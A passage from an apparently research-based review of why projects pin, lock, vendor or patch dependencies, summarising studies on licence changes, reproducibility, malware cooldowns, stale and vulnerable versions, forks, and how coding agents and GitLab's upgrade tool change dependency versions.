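Three of these four changes came in what looks like a minor release, the kind that a caret range accepts. This doesn't violate semantic versioning, whose rules cover whether code written against a library still works, not whether the user may legally run the library. A team that accepts "any 7.x" of Redis has therefore accepted the licence change in 7.4, probably without meaning to.

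Ordinary tests don't fail when a dependency's licence changes, because the software still installs and works as before. Any harm is legal and comes later. A separate licence check can catch the change. In npm projects, a reviewer could also notice it in the lockfile, since Gamage and colleagues found that npm copies licence details there. But all five npm and pnpm developers they interviewed complained that their lockfiles were too long and hard to read.

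Licence problems are easier to miss in vendored copies. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026) points out that dependency analysis tools check only declared dependencies, so copied code can lose its licence information. It cites an estimate that 9.4% of copied blocks of Java code may violate the licence of their source. If an agent resyncs a copy to a version with a new licence, the team's licence scanner may not detect the change.

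Neither of the two npm studies lists licences as a reason, but both are weak evidence about current practice because their data predates all four licence changes. The downgrades date from before July 2017, and the survey of JavaScript developers is from 2020.

### The same output every time

Of the 15 developers interviewed in the lockfile study, nine kept lockfiles in their repositories, and six of those gave identical builds as their main reason. Respondents to the survey on dependency smells agreed most strongly, at 4.9 out of 5, with the statement that a lockfile is the best way to ensure consistent installations. Some developers pin versions in the manifest for the same purpose. In a pull request for its JavaScript library, the monitoring project Lightstep fixed all dependency versions to avoid "build inconsistencies and variation across systems".

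For a scientific result, the exact output can matter more than whether the program is correct. In an invented example, a paper reports that a model classified 84.12% of some images correctly. A newer release of the numerical library adds numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and the script now prints 84.09%. Neither figure is wrong, but anyone checking the paper has to work out whether the difference comes from the library or from a mistake.

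A test that only requires accuracy above 80% passes with both the old and new versions. To reveal the change, a test has to compare the new output with a stored copy of the old output. Many scientific programs allow small numerical differences in their tests so that the tests don't fail on other computers. Similarly, an ordinary build test only checks that the program works, so a team that needs identical files has to compare the files themselves.

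In Rust, discarding the lockfile can make the old version impossible to install normally. Authors can "yank" a release, withdrawing it from general use without deleting it. Cargo ignores yanked releases unless they are listed in the lockfile. One developer told Gamage and colleagues that you can always build such a project with a lockfile but can't without one. A team that had discarded its lockfile would have to recover it from Git.

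Some developers reject this approach. Of the six who didn't commit a lockfile, four said they maintained libraries. Their users' package managers would ignore the lockfile, so locking versions during development would give the maintainers a false sense of security. One developer preferred to install the newest permitted versions every time, because a fix often arrives before anyone notices the bug. An agent that updates everything would suit that developer.

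### Platforms that newer releases leave behind

A library's developers eventually stop supporting old operating systems, processors and language versions. A project that still has users on those platforms can't upgrade to the library's newer releases. Cogo and colleagues found several downgrades made for old versions of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In one package, stack-utils-node-internals, the developer wrote in the commit message that they had locked a dependency to a very specific version that works on Node 0.10.

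Coding agents sometimes hold a version back themselves. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents 60 programming tasks that each invited the use of a library, and recorded which versions the agents declared. One task was a Kotlin project for JDK 7, a very old version of Java. In most runs both agents picked Kotlin 1.5.32 or 1.6.21 to stay compatible. The agent that used the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found its version by building the project with older and older releases of Kotlin. Both agents also kept a Go package at an old version because later versions of the package needed a newer release of Go than the machine had.

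YUL is a tool that checks every version an agent declares and rejects any that excludes the latest release, whatever the agent's reason for choosing it. In the Java tasks, the DeepSeek agent ended on the latest release in all 22 runs where it had first declared an older one. If the Kotlin project was one of the Java tasks, as seems likely, the tool made the agent abandon versions it had chosen for JDK 7. The paper counts all 22 runs as successes. It also counts one run of the other agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, as a failure because that agent kept an older version for compatibility.

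When a release drops support for a platform, tests reveal the problem only if somebody runs them on that platform. In the Go case the old toolchain was on the machine, so an incompatible release would have failed immediately. But if an agent works on a current version of Node while some of the project's users are still on an old one, an upgrade that drops support for the old version passes every test on the agent's machine and breaks the program for those users. npm may warn about an unsupported version of Node if the new release declares which versions it supports, but by default it checks only the version on the agent's machine, so no warning would appear here.

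The same applies to processors and operating systems. A team whose automated tests cover only Linux won't learn that a new release no longer works on Windows. An agent could find out by comparing the release notes with the project's list of supported systems, if there is one.

### Waiting for others to find the malware

On 31 March 2026, someone used a compromised npm account to publish malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library. Those versions added a dependency that installed a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the computer. Projects that waited a few days before taking new releases had a chance to hear about the attack before upgrading.

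Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, studied projects that deliberately delay updates. Since July 2025, Dependabot, GitHub's bot for proposing dependency updates, has had a "cooldown" setting that lets projects make it ignore a new release for a chosen number of days. By the end of April 2026, 135 of the 1,462 popular projects in the study had used it. Two of the researchers read the commits and discussions behind each decision and could find a motive in 92 cases, 83 of which involved security.

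Of the 75 projects that gave security as their only reason for adding a cooldown, 43 were responding to a warning from a security linter, a program that looks for risky settings. So the people who added the cooldown may not have thought hard about its length, which the study found was usually seven days. None of the 135 projects had stopped using cooldowns altogether by the end of the study, though most had started using them fairly recently.

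Companies and governments have also started to delay updates. In *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a report on a meeting about government software, one participant described delaying vendors' updates by a day to several weeks. This gives the vendor time to fix a bad release before customers install it.

Tests offer almost no protection against a malicious release. It usually works like the one before it, because the attacker doesn't want anyone to notice. It can also run code during installation and steal the agent's passwords before the first test starts.

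Dependabot's cooldown applies only to Dependabot. An agent that runs `npm install lib@latest` can get a release published an hour ago unless the team has also set a delay in npm. YUL, which requires the latest release, would even direct an agent to it. Sharma and colleagues criticise cooldowns because they keep projects on outdated code for longer. The disagreement is about which danger is greater, known flaws in old releases or unknown ones planted in new releases. An agent can't settle it from the manifest, but a team that has configured a delay has already decided.

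Pinning protects against malicious updates much less than it seems to. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) found that npm projects had been pinning more since about 2020, after years of pinning less, and links this to worries about malicious updates. The study then simulated a year of installs under different rules. For projects with 498 or more direct and transitive dependencies, pinning the direct ones didn't reduce the risk of receiving a malicious update and could even increase it.

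He et al. attribute this surprising increase to how npm resolves versions. When two packages need incompatible versions of a library, npm installs both, so strict pins can leave a project with more packages to worry about. Only a lockfile keeps transitive dependencies at fixed versions, so an agent that deletes the lockfile is a greater malware risk than one that raises a single pin to a version several weeks old.

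### Why projects patch their copies

Researchers have studied local patches much less than pins. The best evidence on motives comes from developers who fetch a library from a web address instead of npm, often to get a modified version. Their replies to Jafari and colleagues show that they usually need a fix that nobody has published. One developer had sent the library's maintainers a fix for a vulnerability, but the maintainers never merged it, and their system automatically closed the request because it had been open too long.

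Projects hold a version back or change a copy partly because many libraries depend on one person. Zimmermann found that 18% of about 50,000 packages used by actively maintained projects with different owners had only one contributor. If that person disappears, a project with a vendored copy can still apply fixes that other people have proposed, but those people can't keep building new fixes forever on upstream code that never changes.

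A test will catch the loss of such a patch only if whoever fixed the bug also wrote a test for it and kept it in the project's own files. If the test is in the vendored copy, overwriting the copy deletes the test along with the fix.

Other projects remove code from their copy of a library. Redis removed bytecode loading, and the Baidu team removed functions that couldn't work in an enclave. If the copy is overwritten with the upstream version, the removed code returns and upstream's tests still pass. A project therefore has to test that the code is still missing, which people rarely think to do.

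Changes that adapt a library to another platform or build system are easier to protect. A project that compiles everything with one tool may replace the build files that came with the library, and if a resync restores the originals, the build will probably stop with an error. Losing a platform change will probably cause an error too, but only when someone builds for that platform, so an agent on an ordinary laptop may not notice that it has broken the version for a small device.

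Security patches are the most dangerous to lose. One developer told Jafari and colleagues that, because the app handled people's money, the team had switched to its own version of a library to make sure nobody introduced vulnerabilities. Redis's bytecode change, covered with the removals, is also a security patch. Losing such a patch makes no visible difference in normal use, so a test has to imitate an attacker to detect the loss.

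Some teams copy a library without changing it. According to *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), Google keeps all third-party code in its own source tree, and some engineers defend copying as a way to control the risks of depending on strangers. A Go developer in the lockfile interviews advised a collaborator to copy a single file instead of adding a whole dependency for it, since the file had probably not changed. If an agent replaced that copy with the full library, no patch would be lost, but the project would gain the dependency the developer wanted to avoid.

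### Which reasons expire

Some of these reasons disappear when upstream does something, others only when the project itself changes:

| Reason | What ends it | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | A release that fixes it, or a workaround in the project | The library's release notes and the test that failed |
| Clash with another library | A release of the other library that accepts the newer version | That library's declared requirements |
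| Licence | Terms the project can accept | The licence of the exact release |
| Identical output | Nobody needs to repeat the result any more | The paper or product that depends on it |
| Old platform | The project drops the platform | The project's list of supported systems |
| Risk of malware | The waiting period passes without a warning | The release date and security reports |
| Patch for an unreleased fix | Upstream publishes a fix that does the same job | Upstream's code, with the project's own test |
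| Removed feature or security patch | The project no longer needs the protection | The maintainers who know what it protects against |

Of the reasons to hold a version back, only a waiting period has a set end date. A release that is too new on Monday may be fine the following Monday, and a tool can work this out without asking anybody. But each later release starts its own waiting period, so the policy continues to apply after any particular version has cleared it.

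Licences can also change back, at least partly. The Business Source License turns each release into open-source software after at most four years, so a team that can't use Terraform 1.6 today will be able to use it later, though it will be old by then. Redis 8 added a standard open-source licence as an option, but some companies don't accept its conditions about sharing source code. An agent can report such changes, but someone at the company should decide whether the new terms are good enough.

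Of the reasons for pinning a dependency, a regression is the most likely to stop applying without anyone noticing. In the package noise-search, a developer pinned a library to 0.1.13 because 0.1.15 had broken the build, and wrote in the commit message that this was "for now until it is fixed". The message gives the reason for the pin and the condition for removing it, which is more than most do. But it sits in the project's history, where people look only if they suspect there is something to find. Nothing in the manifest prompts them to try upgrading again when 0.1.16 comes out.

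An agent could do that job rather well by finding the message, installing the newer release on a separate branch and running the build that used to fail. If the build passes, the stated reason no longer applies, though the team may have since found another. For Ghost, the agent would have to test the character-set setting, because the test suite might pass without covering it.

Developers seem to remove pins less often than they add them. Over five years, Jafari and colleagues counted 5,814 cases in which somebody changed an existing dependency to an exact pin, and only 1,640 in which somebody changed one back to a form that follows the guidelines. Some of the remaining pins surely still had a purpose, and the count leaves out libraries that a project removed altogether. But the difference fits what developers said in their emails. They pin a library when it breaks, and they have less reason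 to remove the pin when a later release fixes the problem.

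## How old pinned and copied code becomes

If developers add pins more readily than they remove them, many projects should be running on old versions. Vikram and colleagues examined a May 2023 snapshot of the whole Maven ecosystem for Java. Of the 244,819 packages that directly use at least one of Maven's 500 most popular libraries, 148,811 (61%) had at least one stale pin when they were released. The median stale version was 370 days and seven releases behind the newest one the package could have used. The real gap may be larger, because the researchers did not count newer major versions.

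Packages that get a popular library only through another dependency were further behind. Of these, 83% had a stale version, with a median age of 427 days. Their teams had not specified the old version anywhere, because it came with another library they had chosen.

### What newer versions would fix, and what they would break

Many packages share the same stale pins, so the researchers counted each distinct upgrade once. They found 46,365 upgrades that would have made stale direct pins current. About 87% of these would not have changed the number of known vulnerabilities, 9.9% would have reduced it and 2.9% would have increased it. The 4,576 upgrades that would have reduced it would have helped about 22,400 packages, or roughly 15% of those with a stale pin.

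The snapshot was deliberately about a year and a half old, to give people time to discover and report flaws. Some teams may therefore have released their package with a vulnerable library before anyone published a warning about it. This strengthens the case for routine upgrades, because a newer release without the flaw was already available. A team that upgrades only in response to warnings would have stayed on the vulnerable version.

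But the same study shows how often such upgrades break something. Vikram and colleagues built a tool, Pin-Freshener, that runs the tests of other packages that use the same library. It runs each test five times with the old version and five times with the new one, and ignores any test that didn't pass every time with the old version. Only about 12% of the packages with direct stale pins had published their tests in a usable form, so the tool could check 1,308 of the 4,576 upgrades that remove vulnerabilities. In 458 of the upgrades it checked (35%), at least one of the remaining tests failed all five times with the new version.

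All of these were only minor or patch upgrades. A failure in another project's tests doesn't mean the upgrade would break a given project, which may never use the function that changed. But an agent that makes such an upgrade shouldn't rely on the project's own tests alone. Adding the tests of four more packages to those of one package almost doubled the amount of a library's code that the tool exercised.

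### A year of pinning in npm

The Maven figures are for a community where pinning is the default. In npm, ranges are the default and pinning has been growing since about 2020. There, He and colleagues compared pinning and ranges directly by working out which versions npm would have installed for 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other JavaScript projects from GitHub on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. They did this once with each project's real manifest and once with the range operators deleted, which pinned every direct dependency to the lowest version its range allowed.

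With pins, the average number of outdated direct dependencies per project rose from 6.0 to 8.8, and the average number with known vulnerabilities rose from 2.1 to 2.7. The median for vulnerable dependencies was zero in both cases, so they were concentrated in a minority of projects, mostly those with many dependencies. The simulation assumes that nobody changes a pin for the whole year. A team that reviews its pins every month would do better, so these figures best describe teams that pin a library and then forget about it.

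In return, pinning gives little protection from malicious releases, because the typical GitHub project in the sample had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones. He and colleagues counted every place in a project's dependency graph (all its direct and transitive dependencies) where somebody had declared a range, since a malicious release could enter through any of them. They then fitted a statistical model to see how pinning changes that count. For a graph of *n* packages, the change in the logarithm of the count is about

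−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*n*)

The first term is the benefit of pinning, and the second is a penalty that grows with the graph. Putting some sizes into the formula gives these rough results:

| Packages in the graph | Ranges left after pinning all direct dependencies |
|---|---|
| 20 | 23% fewer |
| 150 | 9% fewer |
| 498 | No change |
| 2,000 | 13% more |

About 26% of the GitHub projects were at or above the break-even point of 498. The model assumes that every version range is equally likely to let in an attack, which may not be true of real attacks. The penalty for large graphs arises because npm often installs several versions of the same library. In other ecosystems, He and colleagues expect pinning to have a small benefit but cause more version conflicts.

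Pins do more good in libraries that many others depend on. In a second simulation, the maintainers of 100 well-chosen npm packages pinned all their direct dependencies and checked every update before accepting it. The average reach of an attack on an important package fell by 30%. If npm also let those maintainers pass their locked transitive versions on to users, which it doesn't, the reach would fall by 76%. Both figures assume that the maintainers review updates immediately and never miss an attack. Even so, an agent that loosens a pin in a widely used library may expose many of the projects that depend on it.

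### Vendored copies start out old

A stale pin appears in a manifest, where a tool such as Dependabot can find it and propose an upgrade. Vendored copies usually aren't listed in one. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* measured what happens to these copies, using World of Code, an archive of public repositories. From a random sample of one in a thousand commits, the researchers found 690,500 cases where files had apparently been copied from one project to another. About 7% of these were vendoring.

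When developers vendored code, the newest file they copied was already a median of 107 days old, and in 31% of cases it was more than a year old. The copy then stays that far behind upstream, or falls further behind, until somebody updates it by hand.

Only 10.5% of the vendored copies had a record of where the code came from, and 2.3% had a record of the version. The researchers searched commit messages, linked discussions and parts of the copied files, so they may have missed notes kept elsewhere. But for most copies, an agent would apparently have to work out the base version by comparing the code with old upstream releases.

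The researchers used separate data to study security. They started from files that developers had changed to fix 15,732 known vulnerabilities, and searched the whole archive for commits that had copied a file in its vulnerable state. They found 17,314, of which 87.58% were vendoring. Where a severity score was available, 80% of the commits involved a flaw rated high or critical.

Some of these flaws remained for years. PointCloudLibrary, a library for processing 3D scans, contained code from the compression library zlib and went nearly nine years without the fix for the zlib flaw CVE-2016-9840. The delay depends heavily on the people involved. The maintainers of GDAL, a library for map data, updated their copy of the image library LibTIFF three days after a fix came out, but the fix took at least 61 days to reach the 20,768 repositories that depend on GDAL.

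### Repaired, changed or left alone

The researchers couldn't inspect thousands of copies by hand, so they estimated lower and upper bounds on how many were repaired. The lower bound counts a copy only if upstream's exact fixed file later appears in the project. The upper bound counts a copy if anyone later changed the vulnerable file in any way.

| Kind of copy | Commits | Lower bound | Upper bound | Median delay |
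|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendored | 15,163 | 44.18% | 83.33% | 677 days |
| Synced with upstream, as in a fork | 1,751 | 70.76% | 86.46% | 508 days |
| All, including other kinds | 17,314 | 47.30% | 83.67% | 640 days |

The delay runs from upstream's fix to the change in the copy, and covers only the 13,585 commits for which the researchers could see both. It leaves out copies that nobody changed, so the typical wait is probably longer than 640 days. However, some of the changes may not have been repairs.

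The two bounds differ by 5,936 vendored copies, 39% of the total, whose files somebody changed without ever matching upstream's fixed version. In the invented parser example, the maintainers lowered the nesting limit from 1,000 to 200. If they adopt upstream's memory fix and keep their own limit, the flaw is gone, but one line still differs from upstream's file, so the copy is counted as unrepaired in the lower bound. The same happens if they write their own fix, or if they skip a release and take a later one in which upstream has changed the file again.

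But a developer might also have corrected only a spelling mistake in a comment and left the flaw in place, and the upper bound counts that as a repair. An agent that finds a modified copy has to read the differences before overwriting it. Overwriting would repair a copy where only the comment changed, but it would remove the parser's nesting limit from a copy that has one.

The bounds also affect the comparison between vendored and synced copies. People who sync with upstream usually take its files or commits unchanged, so an exact match is more likely, while people who vendor a library may be more inclined to adapt it. Local patches, rather than neglect, could therefore explain part of the gap between 44% and 71%, especially since the upper bounds are only three points apart.

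That leaves about one vendored copy in six with no later change to the vulnerable file. Many of these may be in abandoned projects, where an old flaw does little harm. But the researchers also found 65 combinations of a project and a vulnerability among projects that operating systems and package collections distribute to users. None had upstream's exact fix, and only seven showed a later change that might have been a repair.

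The security figures also leave out some patched copies, because the study searched for exact copies of vulnerable files and couldn't find any that a team had modified before first committing them. The figures may therefore be least accurate for projects with the most extensive local patches.

### Forks and customised Android systems

A fork is a copy of a whole repository that somebody then develops separately. Like a patched vendored copy, it contains local changes and can fall behind upstream, but it keeps the shared Git history, so researchers can follow individual changes from upstream to the fork and back. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 3,820 forks of popular GitHub projects, each with at least ten stars, at least 100 commits of its own and some activity in the past year.

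Few local changes went back to the original project. The median fork had submitted only 7.19% of its own commits upstream, and across all the forks, 66% of commits never appeared in a pull request. Upstream maintainers accepted 90% of the pull requests they received, so they weren't the main obstacle. In a sample of 5,000 rejected pull requests, only 17% involved any technical objection. More often, somebody had already made the same change, the request broke the project's contribution rules, or the maintainers didn't want the change.

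Zhu and colleagues traced 33,767 commits from the day someone wrote them, through their acceptance upstream, to the day the last participating fork pulled them in. The median commit took just over three days, but one in ten took more than 50. Waiting for forks to pull accounted for 72.9% of the time. These delays are much shorter than the 640 days for vulnerable copied files, but they leave out any fix that a fork never pulled, because it has no arrival date.

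To find useful changes that hadn't spread to related repositories, the researchers filtered half a million of the forks' commits with fixed rules and a language model. They found 12,284 cases in which a commit looked useful to a related repository and could be moved there with little work. Two of the researchers checked 300 of these cases and agreed with the filter on 86%. The filter was strict, so it will have missed others.

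The tool Zhu and colleagues built to spread overdue fixes excludes commits that change only manifests, lockfiles or vendored directories. They explain that forks may pin different versions for their own purposes, so such changes often don't suit another project. A coding agent asked to bring a fork up to date could take the same precaution and leave dependency versions alone.

The researchers also examined 153 security-related cases by hand. In 83 of them, the other repository hadn't applied the fix and was potentially exposed. These gaps aren't equally serious, since they range from missing patches for known vulnerabilities to missing compiler protections and insecure build settings. Because the filter had already selected all 153 cases as probable gaps, the proportion can't be used to estimate how often forks in general lack security fixes.

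Merging upstream's changes into a heavily modified copy is harder than merging them into one that is still similar to upstream. In *Do Customized Android Frameworks Keep Pace with Android?*, Liu, Fazzini and colleagues (2022) examined eight open-source systems based on Android, such as LineageOS, which adds its own security and management features. They found 1,148 merges from upstream between 2009 and 2020 and repeated each one. Git reported conflicts in 474 of them (41.3%). The share ranged from 22% in crDroid, which usually merged changes within a day, to 61% in SlimRoms.

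One conflict involved the code that chooses which network icon a phone displays. LineageOS had its own rules for when to show "4G" or "LTE", and Android's developers had added an option to hide the "plus" versions of the icons. Using only one version would have lost the other's changes. LineageOS's developers kept their own rules and added the new option in two places. Of all the conflicts, 58.1% required a change to the customised system. In the rest, the developers apparently kept their own code. An agent that settled every conflict in upstream's favour would have discarded that code.

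The seven systems that took their updates directly from Android had merged only 9.7% of its releases on average. This figure exaggerates how much they missed, because merging a later release also brings in the changes from earlier ones, and about half of the merges used a version between releases. Liu and colleagues measured the average delay of 24 days from the newest upstream change in each merge, so a security fix from earlier in the batch had waited longer. Most of the eight systems were fairly small community projects, and a phone manufacturer with paid staff may work differently.

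### Old on purpose, or just old

These studies date versions and look up their vulnerabilities, but they don't show what share of old versions somebody chose for a reason. Many Maven packages share the same stale pins, but this doesn't show whether the pins were deliberate, because the packages may all have started from the same example or run into the same bad release.

He et al. found that most npm projects treat all their dependencies alike, either pinning every one or using ranges for all of them. A team that pins everything probably had no specific objection to the next version of any particular library, but it may have wanted to approve each upgrade itself. An agent that raises the versions unasked would still override that decision.

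The study of file copying classified the reasons for only 3,912 of 690,500 copying events, because few commits gave a clear explanation. Among the vendored copies in that group, 70% existed because upstream was broken, slow or unresponsive, and 11% because the team wanted the code to be available offline or to stay the same. Those percentages can't be applied to vendored copies in general, because developers who explain their copying are unusual. The copies they make to get around a problem with upstream or to keep code available are only about five days old when they are added, compared with 107 days for vendored copies as a whole.

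Vulnerability counts also include flaws in library code that a project may never run. If the flaw is in the part of an image library that reads TIFF files, and the project only writes PNG files, an attacker may have no way to trigger it. He and colleagues note that many vulnerabilities are hard to exploit in practice and that developers often treat warnings about them as false alarms. None of the large counts above excludes projects that don't run the vulnerable code, so they overstate the immediate danger by an unknown amount.

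Reachability can also change without any change to the library. If the project that writes PNG files later lets users upload TIFFs, the old version becomes dangerous. Until then, the project's developers might reasonably keep the old version because they know the flaw can't affect them. The studies would count this deliberate pin as an outdated dependency with a known vulnerability.

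## What agents do to dependencies in real projects

When an agent changes a version in a manifest, the edit stays in the project's history, so researchers can count such edits even if nobody recorded the reason for the old version. Singla, Amusuo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates*, counted 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests.

### Version changes in 40,000 pull requests

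The pull requests come from the public AIDev dataset and went to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Five coding agents (Copilot, Devin, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code) wrote 33,596 of them, and people wrote the other 6,618. For each pull request that changed a manifest, Singla and colleagues compared the file before and after to see which dependencies the author had added, removed or moved to another version. They then checked every newly chosen version against a vulnerability database. They counted only vulnerabilities that were already public at the time, so the author could have known about them.

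| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Version updates, as a share of changes | 25.5% | 15.8% |
| Additions and updates | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Those that chose a version with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable choices that only a major upgrade would repair | 340 (36.8%) | 85 (12.9%) |
| Vulnerable versions removed or replaced | 826 | 1,975 |
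| Net effect on vulnerable dependencies | 98 more | 1,316 fewer |

Agents made fewer updates per pull request than people did, even though updates made up a larger share of the agents' changes. The percentages work out to about 13,600 updates by agents and 10,100 by people, who wrote far fewer pull requests, or roughly four updates for every ten agent pull requests and fifteen for every ten human ones.

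More than 97% of the versions that agents chose had no known vulnerability. When they chose a vulnerable one, a patched version existed in about 87% of cases (83% for people), so looking up the version before committing it would have prevented most of these mistakes. Critical vulnerabilities made up 23.3% of those that people introduced and 12.0% of those that agents introduced, though the counts were similar (305 and 290).

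The difference in major upgrades matters more for pins. If only a new major version would repair a dependency, its current version probably belongs to an old series that never received the fix. An agent might mistakenly choose such a version because its model learned it in training. But it might also choose it because the project can't run anything newer, as agents did in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues when they picked an old Kotlin release for JDK 7. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of repair effort ignores a project's compatibility constraints, so it can give the same result in both cases.

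### Why the two groups don't match

Agents' net figures are much worse than people's, mostly because their removals and updates got rid of vulnerable versions less often. When people removed or updated a dependency, they got rid of a vulnerable version 5.85% of the time, against 2.82% for agents. At the human rate, agents would have removed about 1,700 vulnerable versions instead of 826. Agents also chose vulnerable versions more often than people did. If they had done so only as often as people, they would have introduced about 617 instead of 924, which alone would have been enough for their work to remove slightly more vulnerable dependencies than it added.

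The number of vulnerabilities a developer or agent repairs depends heavily on the task. A developer clearing security warnings will repair many, while an agent adding a button to a web page will probably repair none, however careful it is. Singla and colleagues didn't match the pull requests by task, and they use the human figures as context rather than as a controlled comparison.

Very large pull requests were also more common among the human ones. The typical pull request added a similar number of lines in both groups, but the largest quarter added at least 534 lines for humans and 254 for agents. People made an average of 9.6 dependency changes per pull request, compared with 1.6 for agents. A few big clean-ups, each removing dozens of old libraries, could therefore account for much of the human total.

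The dataset includes pull requests that maintainers never merged. The results therefore describe what agents and people proposed, and some of the bad choices may never have reached a project.

### What an edit to a manifest can't reveal

These counts also say little about whether an agent respected a team's decision. Take the invented library `lib` again, and suppose that a team has pinned it at 1.4.2 because 1.5.0 rounds prices wrongly. Under the study's definitions, an agent's edits would count as follows:

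| What the agent does | How the study would count it |
|---|---|
| Raises 1.4.2 to 1.5.0, and neither version has a known vulnerability | An ordinary update |
| Raises 1.4.2 to 1.5.0, which repairs a known vulnerability | An update that removes a vulnerability |
| Goes back from 1.5.0 to a vulnerable 1.4.2 because the prices were wrong | An update that introduces a vulnerability |
| Deletes the lockfile and installs again | Nothing, unless the manifest also changes |
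| Notices the reason for the pin and leaves it alone | Nothing |

The agent's security record improves in the second row, where it breaks the shop's prices, and gets worse in the third, where it repairs them. Both entries are correct, since the researchers set out to measure vulnerabilities. But the first two rows would look the same in the data if the team had pinned 1.4.2 for no reason and then forgotten about it.

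The 13,600 version updates are a rough upper limit on how many pins agents overrode by raising version numbers in these manifests, since the researchers' software may have missed some edits. The true number is surely much lower, because many of the old entries were ranges, many of the pins no longer served a purpose, and in some cases somebody had asked for the upgrade. The limit doesn't cover regenerated lockfiles or overwritten vendored copies.

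A controlled test could show whether agents distinguish deliberate pins from neglected ones, which a count of edits in public projects can't. The test would use pairs of similar repositories that pin the same old version, but only one of each pair would break on the newer release. An agent would get the same task in both, with and without the team's upgrade policy. If it raised both pins whenever the policy was missing, it evidently wasn't checking whether the old version still mattered. If it left both alone, it would avoid breaking anything but would also keep old code that nobody needs. A good agent would treat the two repositories differently.

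### New dependencies and the versions agents give them

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 agent pull requests from the same dataset, in projects written in TypeScript or JavaScript, Python, Go and C#. The agent's code imported at least one library in 29.5% of them, but only 345 pull requests (1.3%) added a new dependency to a manifest. Agents seem to work mostly with what a project already has or what comes with the language.

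Agents added 2,128 dependencies in the 345 pull requests, or about six per pull request. Twist and Zhang explain that a few pull requests created entire new projects and added many libraries at once. A new project has no earlier decision for an agent to undo, but adding a package to an existing project can still disturb a pin. In Composer's example, adding one package creates pressure to raise the version of another.

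Agents gave a version for 75.0% of the new dependencies. Twist and Zhang call this "strong version hygiene" and contrast it with earlier research on conversations with language models, where only about 9% of discussions involving libraries mentioned a version. They also warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The share varied a lot between languages:

| Language | New dependencies | Share with a version |
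|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 95 | 100% |
| Go | 203 | 100% |
| Python | 1,237 | 82.5% |
| C# | 593 | 46.9% |

Some of this reflects the tools more than the agents. npm saves a version range by default, so the study counts an agent that runs the ordinary install command as having specified a version. The study also counts any condition as a version, including `>=1.0`, which accepts every later release. The 75.0% therefore shows that agents usually include some version condition with the library's name, but not that they pin the library or have considered which releases the project can accept.

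The two studies report very different numbers of dependencies added by agents. Singla and colleagues counted nearly 24,000 additions, which made up 45.0% of the agents' dependency changes. That is more than eleven times as many as Twist and Zhang found in a large part of the same pull requests. Twist and Zhang covered fewer languages, but this can't explain much of the difference, because they did cover npm, which accounts for 71.8% of the changes that Singla and colleagues extracted. Twist and Zhang found a new dependency in only nine of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, which looks very low.

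Each team wrote its own software to extract dependencies from diffs, and the teams may have differed in how they handled repositories with many manifests or manifests that agents had just created. Twist and Zhang checked 100 diffs per language by hand, while Singla and colleagues treated any manifest they couldn't read reliably as unchanged. Until somebody reconciles the two sets of results, the 1.3% is a poor basis for claiming that agents rarely touch manifests.

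Twist and Zhang used the dataset as it stood in November 2025, so their results leave out agents released since then. They also ignored lockfiles, because these mostly list libraries that a project doesn't use directly. Ignoring them makes sense for a study of which libraries agents choose, but it means neither team would have seen an agent replace every locked version in a project.

### An upgrade agent with limits

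A general coding agent may change a dependency's version while working on another task. Some companies also offer tools specifically for upgrading dependencies. GitLab (2026), which hosts code and runs automated builds and tests for its customers, announced a public beta of such a tool in July. When a scan finds a vulnerable dependency with an available fix, the tool opens a merge request, GitLab's name for a pull request, that raises the dependency to the nearest fixed version. If the new version breaks the build, an agent tries to repair the project's code.

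GitLab's *Dependency scanning auto-remediation* lists the default limits:

- It handles only vulnerabilities of high severity or above.
- It skips any fixed version that came out in the last seven days.
- It proposes only patch and minor upgrades, unless the customer has switched on the repair agent.
- It keeps at most ten of its merge requests open in a project at a time.

Choosing the nearest fixed version disrupts deliberate pins less than installing the newest one. If `lib` 1.4.2 has a vulnerability and both 1.4.3 and 1.5.0 fix it, the tool should propose 1.4.3, and the shop's prices stay correct. But if only 1.5.0 has the fix, the tool proposes 1.5.0, because a minor upgrade is within the default limit. Limiting the size of the upgrade also gives little protection against licence changes, since Terraform, Akka and Redis all changed their licences in what looked like minor releases.

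The seven-day delay works like Dependabot's cooldown, but here it applies even though all of these upgrades fix known vulnerabilities. A team that considers a flaw urgent would have to upgrade by hand or change the setting.

The repair agent starts work when the project's CI pipeline fails on one of these merge requests. According to GitLab's *Agentic breaking change resolution*, the agent reads the error logs, the library's changelog and release notes, and the places where the project uses the library. It then commits changes to the project's code on the same branch and runs the pipeline again. If it can't get the pipeline to pass, it stops and posts what it found so that a person can continue.

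The tool never merges its own merge requests. It assigns an active maintainer to review each one, and the project's usual approval rules apply. If the project has no active maintainer, the request stays open without a reviewer. GitLab lets the account that opens these requests copy the repository, push a branch, open or update a merge request and start a pipeline, but doesn't give it general developer rights. A bad upgrade can waste people's time, but it shouldn't reach the main branch unless somebody approves it.

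### Whether the tool looks for the reason

None of the material GitLab lists is meant to tell the agent why a project stayed on an old version. The agent might find a comment explaining why while reading the code, but the documentation doesn't describe a step where the agent looks for one, searches the commit history or asks the person who set the pin. The release notes cover what changed in the library, which helps with an ordinary incompatibility, but they can't show that a customer hasn't approved a new feature or that a published result depends on the old version.

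In GitLab's design document *Automated dependency updates*, a job based on dependabot-core changes the version before the language model agent starts, and a separate account opens the merge request. The agent runs only if the new version breaks something, and its task is then to make the project work with that version. If a test fails, the agent is therefore meant to resolve the failure, even though it may be the best evidence that the team was right to hold the library back.

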